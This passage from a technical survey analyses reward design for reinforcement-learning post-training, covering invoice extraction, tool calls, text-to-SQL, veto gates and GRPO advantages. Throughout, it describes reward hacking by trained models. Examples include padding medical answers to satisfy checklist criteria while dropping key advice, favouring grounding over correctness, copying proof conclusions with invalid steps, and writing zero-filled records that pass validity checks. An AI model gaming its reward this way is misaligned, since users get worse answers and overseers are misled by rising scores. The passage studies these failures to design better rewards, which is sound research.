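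This formula can give an invoice record with invented values a higher reward than an incomplete but accurate one. A record of the right length with no correct values scores 0 for fields and 1 for length, so its reward is 0.5. A record with five correct fields and nothing else scores about 0.42 on both measures, so its reward rounds to 0.4.

Rounding also hides small errors. An invoice record of the right length with 11 of its 12 fields correct averages 0.96, which rounds to 1.0, the same reward as a perfect record. Nesting exaggerates small errors, because the algorithm compares only the outermost fields. If the record stored its three lines in a single list, one wrong quantity would make the whole list count as wrong.

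Agarwal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward and a separate reward for using the required tags, then gave it supervised training. On their extraction test, the model matched an average of 62.41% of fields, compared with 42.88% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.43% for the much larger DeepSeek R1. They did not test other rewards, and the supervised stage may account for much of the result.

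### Scores for tool calls

A tool call has a small number of distinct parts: the name of the tool, the names of its parameters and their values. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score each part separately. For a reference with one call, the calculation has four steps:

1. Tool names earn up to 1 point, by Jaccard similarity.
2. Parameter names earn up to 1 point, by the same measure.
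3. Each parameter with exactly the right value earns 1 point.
4. The total, divided by the maximum possible, is multiplied by 6 and reduced by 3, which gives a correctness reward from −3 to 3.

If the reference contains several calls, the program pairs them with the model's calls in the way that gives the highest total. A separate format reward adds 1 if the required sections of the response appear in the right order.

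Suppose an agent should call `book_invoice` with a supplier, a date and a total. The maximum is 5 points.

| Model's call | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Wrong total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| `cancel_invoice` with the correct arguments | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

Under this formula, a call that cancels the invoice gets the same score as one that books it with one wrong value. The problem is worse in longer calls, because the tool's name is worth a fifth of the points here but only a twelfth in a call with ten parameters.

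*MATCH* (2026) calls this problem credit leakage and gives credit for arguments only if the tool's name is right. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also requires a parameter's name to be right before its value earns credit. Both still give partial credit, but not for parts of a call that are meaningless because an earlier part is wrong.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1 uses a binary reward, which gives no credit to a partly correct call. Comparing its scores with ToolRL's would not show which reward is better, because separate projects usually differ in more than the reward. Qian and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly by making the correctness reward progressively coarser while keeping the models, the 4,000 training examples and the rest of the method fixed. The table shows overall accuracy on BFCL.

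| Correctness reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.41 | 33.04 | 22.09 |
| Full partial credit | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Names must match exactly, credit for each value | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| All arguments of a call must match exactly | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Everything must match exactly | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

Full partial credit beat the all-or-nothing reward on all three models, by 9.5, 1.6 and 8.2 points. The gain was smallest for Qwen2.5-3B, which was the most accurate before training. This fits the argument about sparse rewards, since a model that already gets many calls right will more often have both successes and failures in a group. Three models are too few to establish the pattern. Qian and colleagues also report a single figure for each setting, so the 1.6-point gain could be chance.

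The gains also came from different skills. On one set of tests of the written call, Llama's accuracy was 74.38% with full partial credit and 52.00% with the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored almost the same with both, at 77.96% and 76.44%. Its large gain was in recognising when none of the available tools fitted the request, which it did in 56.44% of cases with partial credit and 12.24% with the all-or-nothing reward. It is not obvious why finer credit for tool calls would teach a model when to avoid them.

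Further experiments by Qian and colleagues show that the weight of partial credit and the behavior it rewards also affect accuracy. When they shrank the correctness reward to a range of −1 to 1, so that its maximum equalled that of the format reward, accuracy fell by 6.7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by less than 2 for the other two models. They also added credit for longer reasoning, up to a target of 512. The models wrote longer reasoning, but accuracy fell from 46.20% to 33.23% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 52.98% to 48.89% for Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama gained less than a point. A graded score should rise as the output gets closer to a correct call, and longer reasoning does not necessarily bring it closer.

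### The dispute over database queries

The case for all-or-nothing rewards is stronger in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. The simplest reward for this task is 1 if the query returns the same result as the reference and 0 otherwise. According to *Reward-SQL* (2025), this reward is extremely sparse and gives no clue about where a query went wrong. A long query built from several intermediate ones can receive 0 whether its only mistake is in the final clause or it is wrong throughout. Reward-SQL instead distributes credit over the intermediate queries, each of which a database can execute.

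Reasoning-SQL, a 2025 method by Pourreza and colleagues, adds several kinds of partial credit to the reward for correct execution. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes the method's reward as a weighted sum of five terms. One is for returning the correct result, and the others measure the choice of tables and columns, the overlap of short word sequences with the reference, valid syntax, and a second language model's assessment of whether the query has the intended meaning. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), the partial credit is meant to provide a denser signal than execution alone, which is binary.

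*Progress-SQL* (2026) describes rewards based on the share of columns and cells in the result that match, so a query that gets nine of ten suppliers right can earn partial credit. This does not help with the invoice count above, because its result is a single number. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a language model count the textual changes $x$ between a query and the reference and sets the reward to $1/(x+1)$. One change halves the reward, whether it is harmless or reverses the meaning of the query.

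Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argue against such additions. Their reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the query returns the correct result} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it runs but returns a different result} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Reward Blindness* classes this as an execution-only reward with values of 0 and 1, but the 0.1 is partial credit for form. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 0.2 in the same case. ReEx-SQL gives much more credit, with half of the execution reward going to a query that runs but returns the wrong result.

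A query that runs but returns the wrong result may deserve some credit, because a model that can write queries that run is closer to learning the task. For the user, however, a wrong number may be worse than an error message, which makes the failure visible. A small credit, such as 0.1, stays well below the reward for a correct answer.

Yao and colleagues leave out the other terms for two reasons. They argue that elaborate rewards encourage reward hacking, since a model can earn credit for similar words or the right tables without answering the question. They also tried more fine-grained rewards and observed what they call "lazy" behaviour, in which the model settled for easy short-term credit. They report no figures for these trials, so the observation is hard to assess.

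Their numerical evidence comes from comparisons with other projects. For the closest comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, the model Reasoning-SQL used, on questions from BIRD, a large text-to-SQL benchmark. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the correct result.

| Test set | Reasoning-SQL | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD (development set) | 64.21 | 66.49 |
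| Spider | 81.43 | 87.20 |
| Spider-DK | 73.03 | 75.10 |

The simpler reward scores higher, but the training data also differed. Yao and colleagues removed training questions whose reference query returned nothing, while Reasoning-SQL used language models to filter its data. Yao and colleagues also took Reasoning-SQL's scores from its paper and were unsure whether its model had received extra help in finding the relevant tables.

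Such differences could easily account for the 2.3-point gap on BIRD. In other experiments by Yao and colleagues, filtering synthetic training data raised the BIRD score by 1.9 points, and a better prompt raised it by 2.6. The 5.8-point gap on Spider is larger, but the same uncertainties apply.

Comparisons with two other methods have similar problems. Think2SQL, which gives credit for the precision, recall and size of the query's result, scored 56.1 on BIRD, while Yao and colleagues' method scored 63.9 with the same base model. Think2SQL also used supervised training first. SQL-R1 adds credit for syntax, format and length. When both methods started from the OmniSQL-7B model and took a majority vote over several queries, Yao and colleagues' method scored 69.4 on BIRD and 88.6 on Spider, compared with 66.6 and 88.7 for SQL-R1.

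The experiments that hold the model and data fixed, by Lu and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues, both favour partial credit, but they concern JSON and tool calls, so their results may not transfer to SQL. The arguments of a tool call can usually be right or wrong independently, so a call with four of five arguments correct is normally closer to the goal than a call with one correct. The parts of an SQL query depend on each other, and a single wrong comparison can change the entire result. Many different queries can also be correct, so similarity to one reference query is a poor guide to correctness.

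The models also differed in how often they succeeded before training. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct already answered 61.5% of the BIRD development questions correctly, and Yao and colleagues sampled 16 queries for each training question. Many groups of 16 would therefore have contained both correct and incorrect queries, which even an all-or-nothing reward would have scored differently. Harder questions would be a better test of partial credit. On the SQLite part of Spider 2.0, a more difficult benchmark, the 14B version of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 answered only 16.3% of questions correctly even after training.

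## Combining the check and the score by sum, product or cut-off

A designer with a gate $g$ and a graded score $s$ must choose a formula to combine them. The formula determines whether an accurate record that fails the gate can receive a higher reward than a poor record that passes, and whether improving a record that remains invalid increases its reward.

### Four formulas

A weighted sum adds the two parts, with positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

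$$r = \alpha\, g + \beta\, s$$

A product multiplies them, so an invalid output gets zero:

$$r = g\, s$$

A floor penalty with a score above it, which is the form of the basic invoice reward, gives every invalid output a fixed reward $f$:

$$r = g\, s + (1-g)\, f$$

A cut-off pays one reward only if another reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$r = a + \mathbf{1}[a \ge \tau]\; b$$

Here $a$ is the reward that always counts, $b$ is the conditional credit, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An invoice reward could use field accuracy as $a$ and add a bonus for brevity, $b$, only when at least 11 of the 12 fields are right. The paper on GDPO, a variant of GRPO, tested this kind of conditional credit.

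When the gate is binary, the product is the same as a floor penalty of zero. A cut-off with $a = g$, $b = s$ and $\tau = 1$ then gives valid outputs a reward of $1 + s$ and invalid outputs 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns this cut-off into a floor penalty of −1 without changing GRPO's advantages, because the group mean also falls by 1.

The table applies the formulas to three records from the first invoice group and a new one, E. Record E has the right supplier and date but a zero for every figure. It passes the gate because its arithmetic is consistent, and its score is 2/12.

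| Record | Correct fields | Valid | Sum, $\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0.7$ | Sum, $\alpha=0.6$, $\beta=0.4$ | Product | Floor of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everything correct | 12 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D, misread quantity, other figures changed to fit | 9 | Yes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C, misread quantity, all else correct | 11 | No | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| E, zeros for every figure | 2 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

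Only the first sum ranks C above E. A clerk would also prefer C, since it needs one correction and E needs ten. An accounting system that rejects C outright can't use its 11 correct fields, although booking an invoice for zero is hardly better. A veto therefore makes most sense when nobody will repair a failed output.

### When a weighted sum acts as a veto

In a true veto, the worst valid output outranks the best invalid one:

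$$\min_{y:\,g(x,y)=1} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y:\,g(x,y)=0} r(x,y)$$

With a weighted sum, the worst valid output gets $\alpha + \beta s_{\min}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score among valid outputs. The best invalid output gets $\beta s_{\max}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest score among invalid outputs. The condition therefore becomes

$$\alpha > \beta\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

An invoice record can pass the validity check with every field wrong, so $s_{\min}=0$. If the supplier printed the wrong total, a record can also fail the check with every field right, so $s_{\max}=1$. Therefore $\alpha$ must be larger than $\beta$. With several graded terms, the check's weight must exceed the total an invalid output could still earn from those terms.

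The reward an invalid output can receive depends on which validity check it fails. A record that does not parse usually has no fields to compare with the reference, so its score is zero and any positive $\alpha$ gives it a lower reward than any valid record. The weights matter more for records that parse but fail the schema or consistency check.

TRACE meets this condition, because it gives an invalid output −2 and the worst valid one −1. RL-Struct may not. It gives 1.0 for valid syntax and up to 1.9 in total for required keys, the code fence and content. If unparseable text can receive those other terms, it could outrank valid JSON that lacks the keys. In Hu and Wu's ablation without the syntax term, more outputs counted as structurally accurate than as valid JSON, which suggests that unparseable text can receive at least one of those terms.

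A reward that subtracts a format penalty and then clips the result can also fail the condition. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model on a single competition problem whose answer is 117. Their reward works as follows:

1. A final box containing 117 earns 1.0.
2. A box containing 118, the result of counting one solution twice, earns 0.6.
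3. Any other response earns up to 0.6 for reaching five milestones in the reasoning.
4. A response that does not end with the box loses 0.5, and one that repeats itself without reaching 117 loses 0.3.
5. A negative total becomes zero.

A response that boxes the correct answer, 117, and then adds a closing remark gets 0.5, less than the 0.6 for a response that ends with a near miss, 118, in the box. A response with no box can earn at most 0.1, from its reasoning, because the parser finds no answer.

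The penalty is large enough to reverse that ranking but too small to act as a veto, which would put every badly formatted response below every well-formatted one. A response that ends with a wrong number in the box and reaches no milestone gets 0, less than the 0.5 for the badly formatted 117. A well-formatted response that repeats itself can fall to −0.3, so the format penalty would have to exceed 1.3 to act as a veto without clipping. No penalty can do this if rewards are clipped, because no response can then get less than the worst well-formatted one.

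Breaking the ordering condition did not stop the model from learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of samples before training with this reward and 92.2% after. A correct answer in the right format still earned far more than any other response. The experiment used only one problem, so it is little guide to how often the misranking would do harm.

### Paying for improvements to failed outputs

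A weighted sum can meet the ordering condition and still differ from a hard gate, because its reward for invalid outputs varies with their score, while the gate gives them all the same reward. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each additional correct field adds 0.03 to an invoice record's reward, even if the record still fails the consistency check. This helps if better invalid records tend to lead to valid ones, but does harm if the model can easily raise the score without coming closer to validity.

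Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared gates in mathematics, where the harmful case is plausible. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 problems that ask for a proof. A language model judged whether each proof was correct and rated its reasoning from 1 to 5. Writing $c$ for correctness and $p$ for the rating, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, p/4) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

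They compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which can give incorrect proofs some reward, and with a linear combination of correctness and rating.

| Gate | Accuracy (%) | Incorrect responses rated 3 or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65 | 0.0 |
| Soft | 41.30 | 18.7 |
| None | 39.13 | 34.2 |

The soft gate lost 4.35 points and the linear combination 6.52. If the combination kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, every correct proof earned at least 0.7 and every incorrect one at most 0.4, so correct proofs already ranked above incorrect ones. The loss would then have come from giving incorrect proofs different scores. When every proof in a group is wrong, the linear combination gives the highest reward to the most fluent, while the hard gate gives them all zero, so the group has no effect on training. Tu and colleagues point out that these problems include the claim to be proved, so a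 model can copy the conclusion and pad it with invalid steps.

The evidence is thin, because the test set has only 46 problems and the gaps are two and three problems. The 0.0% in the last column may also simply follow from the reward's design, since a hard gate gives no reward for the rating of an incorrect proof. For structured output, the danger is probably smaller when the score compares fields with a reference, because fluent writing does not make a wrong amount match.

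### Compensation

Compensation means making up for failure on one criterion with credit on another. A weighted sum allows this at a fixed rate. Suppose a reward has $m$ pass-or-fail criteria with positive weights $w_i$, and the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$, so a given rise in $p_i$ increases it by the same amount whether the model meets all the other criteria or none. If two criteria have equal weight, the model can gain more reward by improving on whichever is easier to improve.

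*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies compensation between criteria in medical advice. Each prompt comes with a checklist of criteria, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets. The usual reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts. Sending the patient to emergency care might then earn as much as a reminder to drink water, although the reminder requires almost no clinical judgement.

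The researchers first edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the deletion could barely be distinguished from a rewording.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria like those in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find in the answer. With the sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians'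 criteria for the case.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. If the model meets the criteria independently, the benefit of becoming more likely to meet one criterion is proportional to the product of the probabilities of meeting the others in its group. In a group of four criteria, each met half the time, improving on one raises the expected reward by an eighth as much as it would if the model always met the other three. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

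The table gives averages over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, unchanged, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
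| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost with the sum. Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference, so how the reward combined the criteria mattered more than either. But every trained model still scored well below the untrained one. ProRubric still adds up its groups, and its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

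These results are evidence against adding up separate rewards, but they do not show that a veto is the best replacement. Partial credit within a group of criteria and a single overall score both did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that a hard conjunction is better. Merging all the criteria into one group gave an appropriateness of 36.9, but about two thirds of the GRPO groups then contained identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

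The effect also varied by type of text. In a separate comparison, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. These are all free-text tasks, where a model can always add another sentence to gain another point. It cannot do this in a record with 12 fixed fields. Such compensation is more likely where a schema allows optional fields, comments or lists of any length.

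### A search agent with a gated bonus

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book (Verma, 2026), describes compensation between reward terms in an agent that answers questions by calling a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The two positive terms were F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, and grounding, which measures agreement between the answer and the retrieved passages. The other three penalized the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

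At step 500 of one training run, the reward was rising and 26.8% of answers on held-out questions matched the reference exactly. At step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, grounding had reached about 88%, and exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The book's text puts the point where reward and accuracy diverged at about step 1,302, but its table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. Doubling the maximum length did not prevent a later collapse, so Verma blames the structure of the reward.

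Verma argues that new weights would only move the problem. The ordering condition implies that a large enough weight stops the exchange when the check is binary. Verma's argument is stronger, however, because F1, the measure of correctness, is graded. If F1 could take any value, then under any finite weight a small enough loss of F1 would lower the reward by less than some available gain in grounding would raise it.

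The replacement multiplies the four other terms by a function of correctness. Writing $F$ for the F1 score and $u$ for the combined value of the other terms, the reward becomes

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,u, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

The multiplier $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F=0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect one. Unlike a binary gate, this smooth gate still gives an almost correct answer some credit for grounding. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is a weaker reason, since the policy gradient never differentiates the reward.

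According to Verma, the reward hacking stopped, and a run without the gate kept training but did worse. The book also warns that the gate stays closed if almost every answer has an F1 of zero.

Another weakness of the formula for structured output is that the gate cancels penalties as well as credit. When the final answer is completely wrong, a malformed tool call does not lower the reward, so the reward no longer discourages invalid calls in the cases where they may have caused the failure. A designer who wants to gate the bonuses could leave the penalty for malformed calls outside the product.

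### Vetoes over graded scores

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, put a veto on top of a checklist score for open-ended instructions. At each training step, a language model compares the highest-scoring response with one that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the response seems to exploit a criterion, the model rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the exploit. The reward is the share of all criteria met, multiplied by the verdicts on these added rules:

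$$r_{\text{veto}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{R}} v_k \;\times \prod_{k \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{resist}}} v_k$$

Each verdict $v_k$ is 0 or 1, $\mathcal{R}$ is the full set of criteria, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{resist}}$ is the subset of added rules. A response that breaks any added rule gets zero reward, however many other criteria it meets.

The added rules also count in the average, so a response that follows every rule but meets no other criterion scores slightly above zero. The formula therefore satisfies the strict ordering condition that a simple product can fail. Counting the rules also rewards the model for following them. With five ordinary criteria and one added rule, a response that meets three of the five and follows the rule gets 4/6 rather than 3/5.

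*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward for passing a detector of known exploits, because a model could learn to satisfy the detector instead of the user. Each generated image receives a preference score, centred on zero, from a model of human taste. If the detector finds an exploit, such as garbled text that nobody requested, a veto sets a positive preference score to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. The image keeps its credit for containing what the prompt asked for, so the veto affects only the part of the reward that the exploit had inflated.

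*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader veto for answers about images. It combines a reward for the final answer with a weighted share of the criteria met. A confirmed pitfall, such as a common hallucination, cancels both. The veto does not affect a separate format reward, so a hallucinated answer can still earn credit for its format.

All three designs rely on language models to decide when the veto applies, and none of the projects tests a parser or a schema. CARE was the only method in its comparison whose win rate against GPT-4.1's responses kept rising over 300 training steps, but this result reflects the changing checklist as well as the veto. For structured output, a parsing failure justifies cancelling all credit because it makes the whole record unusable, while a fault confined to one field may justify cancelling only the credit that depends on that field.

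### Products and thresholds when the check has degrees

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that a product and a gated penalty give the same reward when the task reward is binary. Their method, GR3, discourages long responses by multiplying the task reward $R$ by a factor $S$ between 0 and 1 that falls as the response gets longer. The gated penalty instead subtracts $1-S$ from the reward, but only for successful responses. If $R=0$, both methods give 0. If $R=1$, the product is $S$ and the gated penalty gives $1-(1-S)=S$.

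Both differ from an ordinary sum, $R + \lambda S$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on brevity. The sum rewards a shorter response by the same amount whether or not it is correct, while the product gives brevity no value when $R=0$ and its full value when $R=1$. Li, Lou and colleagues report that with the sum, responses shortened rapidly and task performance became much worse at every weight they tried.

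The equivalence does not hold when the task reward is continuous. For a chat model with such a reward, the researchers applied the length penalty only above a threshold. Every threshold they tried gave a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and made responses shorter than the untrained model's. The product matched ordinary GRPO's task reward. The researchers attribute the difference to the sudden change at the threshold.

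This could do harm partly because the threshold switches on a penalty. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the penalty is 0.05. A response that scores 0.81 falls to 0.76, below a response that scores 0.79 and receives no penalty, so the reward discourages a small improvement in quality. A validity gate switches on credit instead, so the jump in reward favours the better output. The finding is therefore good evidence against thresholds for length penalties but weaker evidence against thresholds for credit.

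A drawback of a threshold for credit is that it ignores differences between scores on the same side of it. If an invoice reward gives a bonus only for 11 or more correct fields, a model that improves from 5 to 10 gets none of it. A product would give part of the bonus for each additional correct field.

The check can also be a soft gate, which lowers the reward in proportion to the violation. The invoice has four equations, one for each line and one for the total, and record C breaks one of them. A soft gate could multiply C's score of 11/12 by 3/4 to give 0.69, just below D's 0.75 and well above the score for the record of zeros. A reward design called Hero also has hard and soft gates.

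A softened gate deliberately gives up the ordering condition. That is reasonable for the consistency check, which may be wrong about taxes, discounts or a total the supplier misprinted. It is harder to justify for parsing, because a strict accounting system gets no data from a record that is 99% valid. A designer can use a hard gate for parsing and the schema, and a softened gate for consistency.

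### What a larger floor penalty buys

A lower floor makes failure more expensive, which raises the value of avoiding it. The model can avoid failure by becoming more accurate or by attempting less. Suppose it can write a safe record that always passes with a score of $s_0$, or attempt the full invoice, which scores $s_1$ if it passes and gets $f$ if it fails. If the attempt passes with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p\,s_1 + (1-p)f$. This is higher than $s_0$ when

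$$p > p^* = \frac{s_0 - f}{s_1 - f}$$

The record of zeros is a safe record with $s_0 = 2/12$. If a full attempt scores 0.8 on average when it passes, the break-even probability $p^*$ is 21% with a floor of 0, 65% with a floor of −1 and 94% with a floor of −10. With the floor of −10, a model whose full attempts pass 90% of the time would get a higher average reward by writing zeros.

An attempt has a higher expected reward than an empty record only if its failure rate is below $1 - p^* = (s_1 - s_0)/(s_1 - f)$. For large penalties, this threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the penalty, at about 6% for −10 and 0.6% for −100. A large penalty is therefore useful only if the model can already keep its failure rate below the threshold, or if an empty record really is better than a small risk of an invalid one.

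A model can also attempt only part of the task. The next table adds a record with the supplier, the date and the first line, zeros for the other lines, and a total that matches the first line. This record has five correct fields. The chances of passing are assumed.

| Record | Chance of passing | Score if valid | Expected reward, floor 0 | Floor −1 | Floor −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros for every figure | 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
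| First line only | 90% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.28 | −0.63 |
| Full attempt | 70% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.26 | −2.44 |

As the floor falls, the best choice changes from the full attempt to the single line and then to the zeros. A designer who watched only the valid rate would see it rise from 70% to 90% to 100% and miss that the records were becoming less useful. This comparison uses average reward, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a penalty ten times larger does not make every update ten times stronger.

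Another remedy is to reduce the reward for the safe record. If the supplier and date earned nothing by themselves and $s_1$ stayed at 0.8, the break-even probability would fall to 0% with a floor of 0 and to 56% with a floor of −1. With a floor of −10 it would still be 93%, because the penalty is much larger than $s_1$. Requiring positive figures in the schema would rule out the zeros, but a record with three invented lines, each for one item at 1.00, and a total of 3.00 would still pass and earn the same 2/12.

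The same calculation applies to the format rule that Zeng and colleagues tested on base models, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one and −1 for the wrong format. Suppose a serious attempt breaks the format with probability $q$ and is correct 10% of the time when its format is right. Its expected reward is $0.1(1-q) - q$, which exceeds the 0 earned by a wrong guess in the right format only if $q$ is below about 9%. With a floor of zero, the wrong format earns 0 instead of −1, and the serious attempt has the higher expected reward at any $q$ below 100%. This is consistent with the better results of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which combined a strict format rule with a floor of zero.

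## How comparison within a group changes the effect of a penalty

The break-even calculation for safe records assumed that training responds to average reward. GRPO instead responds to how many standard deviations each reward is from its group's mean. This limits a penalty's effect on an invalid output and lets the penalty change the advantages of valid outputs in the same group.

### Only relative gaps count

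Suppose every reward $r_i$ in a group becomes $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} = A_i$$

Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 therefore produce the same update as rewards of −0.1, −0.4, −0.7 and −1, or of 90, 60, 30 and 0. Most programs add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, so the updates differ noticeably only when the rewards in a group are almost identical.

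The size of a floor penalty is therefore meaningful only relative to the range of the graded score. TRACE gives invalid outputs −2 and valid ones between −1 and 1. Adding 1 to these scores and halving them puts valid outputs between 0 and 1 and invalid ones at −0.5. NP-ENGINE gives infeasible solutions −1.5 and feasible ones up to 1 for quality. Its penalty is smaller than TRACE's before rescaling, but three times as large when both are on the same scale.

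In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) claim that the sign of the reward matters because non-negative rewards keep pulling the model towards the best outputs in each group, even when all of them are imperfect early in training. They train small models to inspect the record of an AI agent that has strayed from its task and decide whether to roll the agent back or call a human. The models answer in JSON with a fixed set of keys. The reward is a weighted sum of nine components, each between 0 and 1. Eight concern the form of the answer, and the ninth is a language model's judgement of its content.

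GRPO creates this pull whether the rewards are positive or negative. El Hamraoui and colleagues use the same group normalisation, so subtracting 100 from every reward would make them all negative but leave the advantages unchanged. Training worked well, raising the mean reward from 0.56 to 4.80 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 3.68 to 5.15 for a 2-billion-parameter Granite model. But both models trained on non-negative rewards, so these results can't show that the sign helped.

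The claim could still be partly true in two ways. In basic REINFORCE, which has no baseline, the sign of the reward matters because a positive reward raises the probability of every sampled output that receives it. And when every component lies between 0 and 1, failing one can lower the reward by at most its weight, so an invalid output cannot score far below a poor valid one. Changing the floor from −10 to 0 while leaving the valid scores alone changes the update by narrowing the gap between valid and invalid outputs, and any other pair of numbers with the same relative gap would have the same effect.

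### Four records and three penalties

Suppose the model samples four records of an invoice. Three are valid and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the fourth does not parse. The table gives their advantages under three floor penalties.

| Floor penalty | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.3 | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| −1 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.14 | −1.66 |
| −10 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 | −1.73 |

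Making the penalty ten times larger, from −1 to −10, hardly changes the advantage of the invalid record but changes the advantages of the valid ones much more. If the invalid record scores 0, the update makes the record that scored 0.3 less likely. If the invalid record scores below −0.6, the group mean falls under 0.3 and the update makes the 0.3 record more likely. At −10, the 0.3 record gets 80% as much reinforcement as the best record, though its score is only a third as high.

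To see why, let $p$ be the share of valid outputs in the group, $m$ and $v$ the mean and variance of their scores, and $D = m - f$ the gap between the average valid output and the floor. The mean and variance of the whole group are

$$\mu = m - (1-p)D, \qquad \sigma^2 = p\,v + p(1-p)D^2$$

The first term of the variance comes from differences in quality among valid outputs, and the second from the gap between valid and invalid ones. In the example, quality differences account for 40% of the variance with a floor of 0, 9% with a floor of −1 and 0.2% with a floor of −10. GRPO's squared advantages always sum to $G$, so a larger penalty leaves a smaller share of that total for quality differences.

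Now let the penalty grow without limit. If $k$ of the $G$ outputs are invalid, $p$ equals $(G-k)/G$ and the advantages approach

$$A_{\text{valid}} \to \sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} \to -\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

After normalization, two valid outputs with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ differ by $(s_i - s_j)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. This difference shrinks in proportion to $1/D$ as the gap $D$ between valid and invalid scores grows. With one invalid record out of four, the normalized scores approach 0.58 for the valid records and −1.73 for the invalid one, and a floor of −10 already brings them close to these limits. Lowering the floor to −100 would add almost nothing to the penalty for the invalid record, but would cut the differences between valid records to about a tenth of their size at −10.

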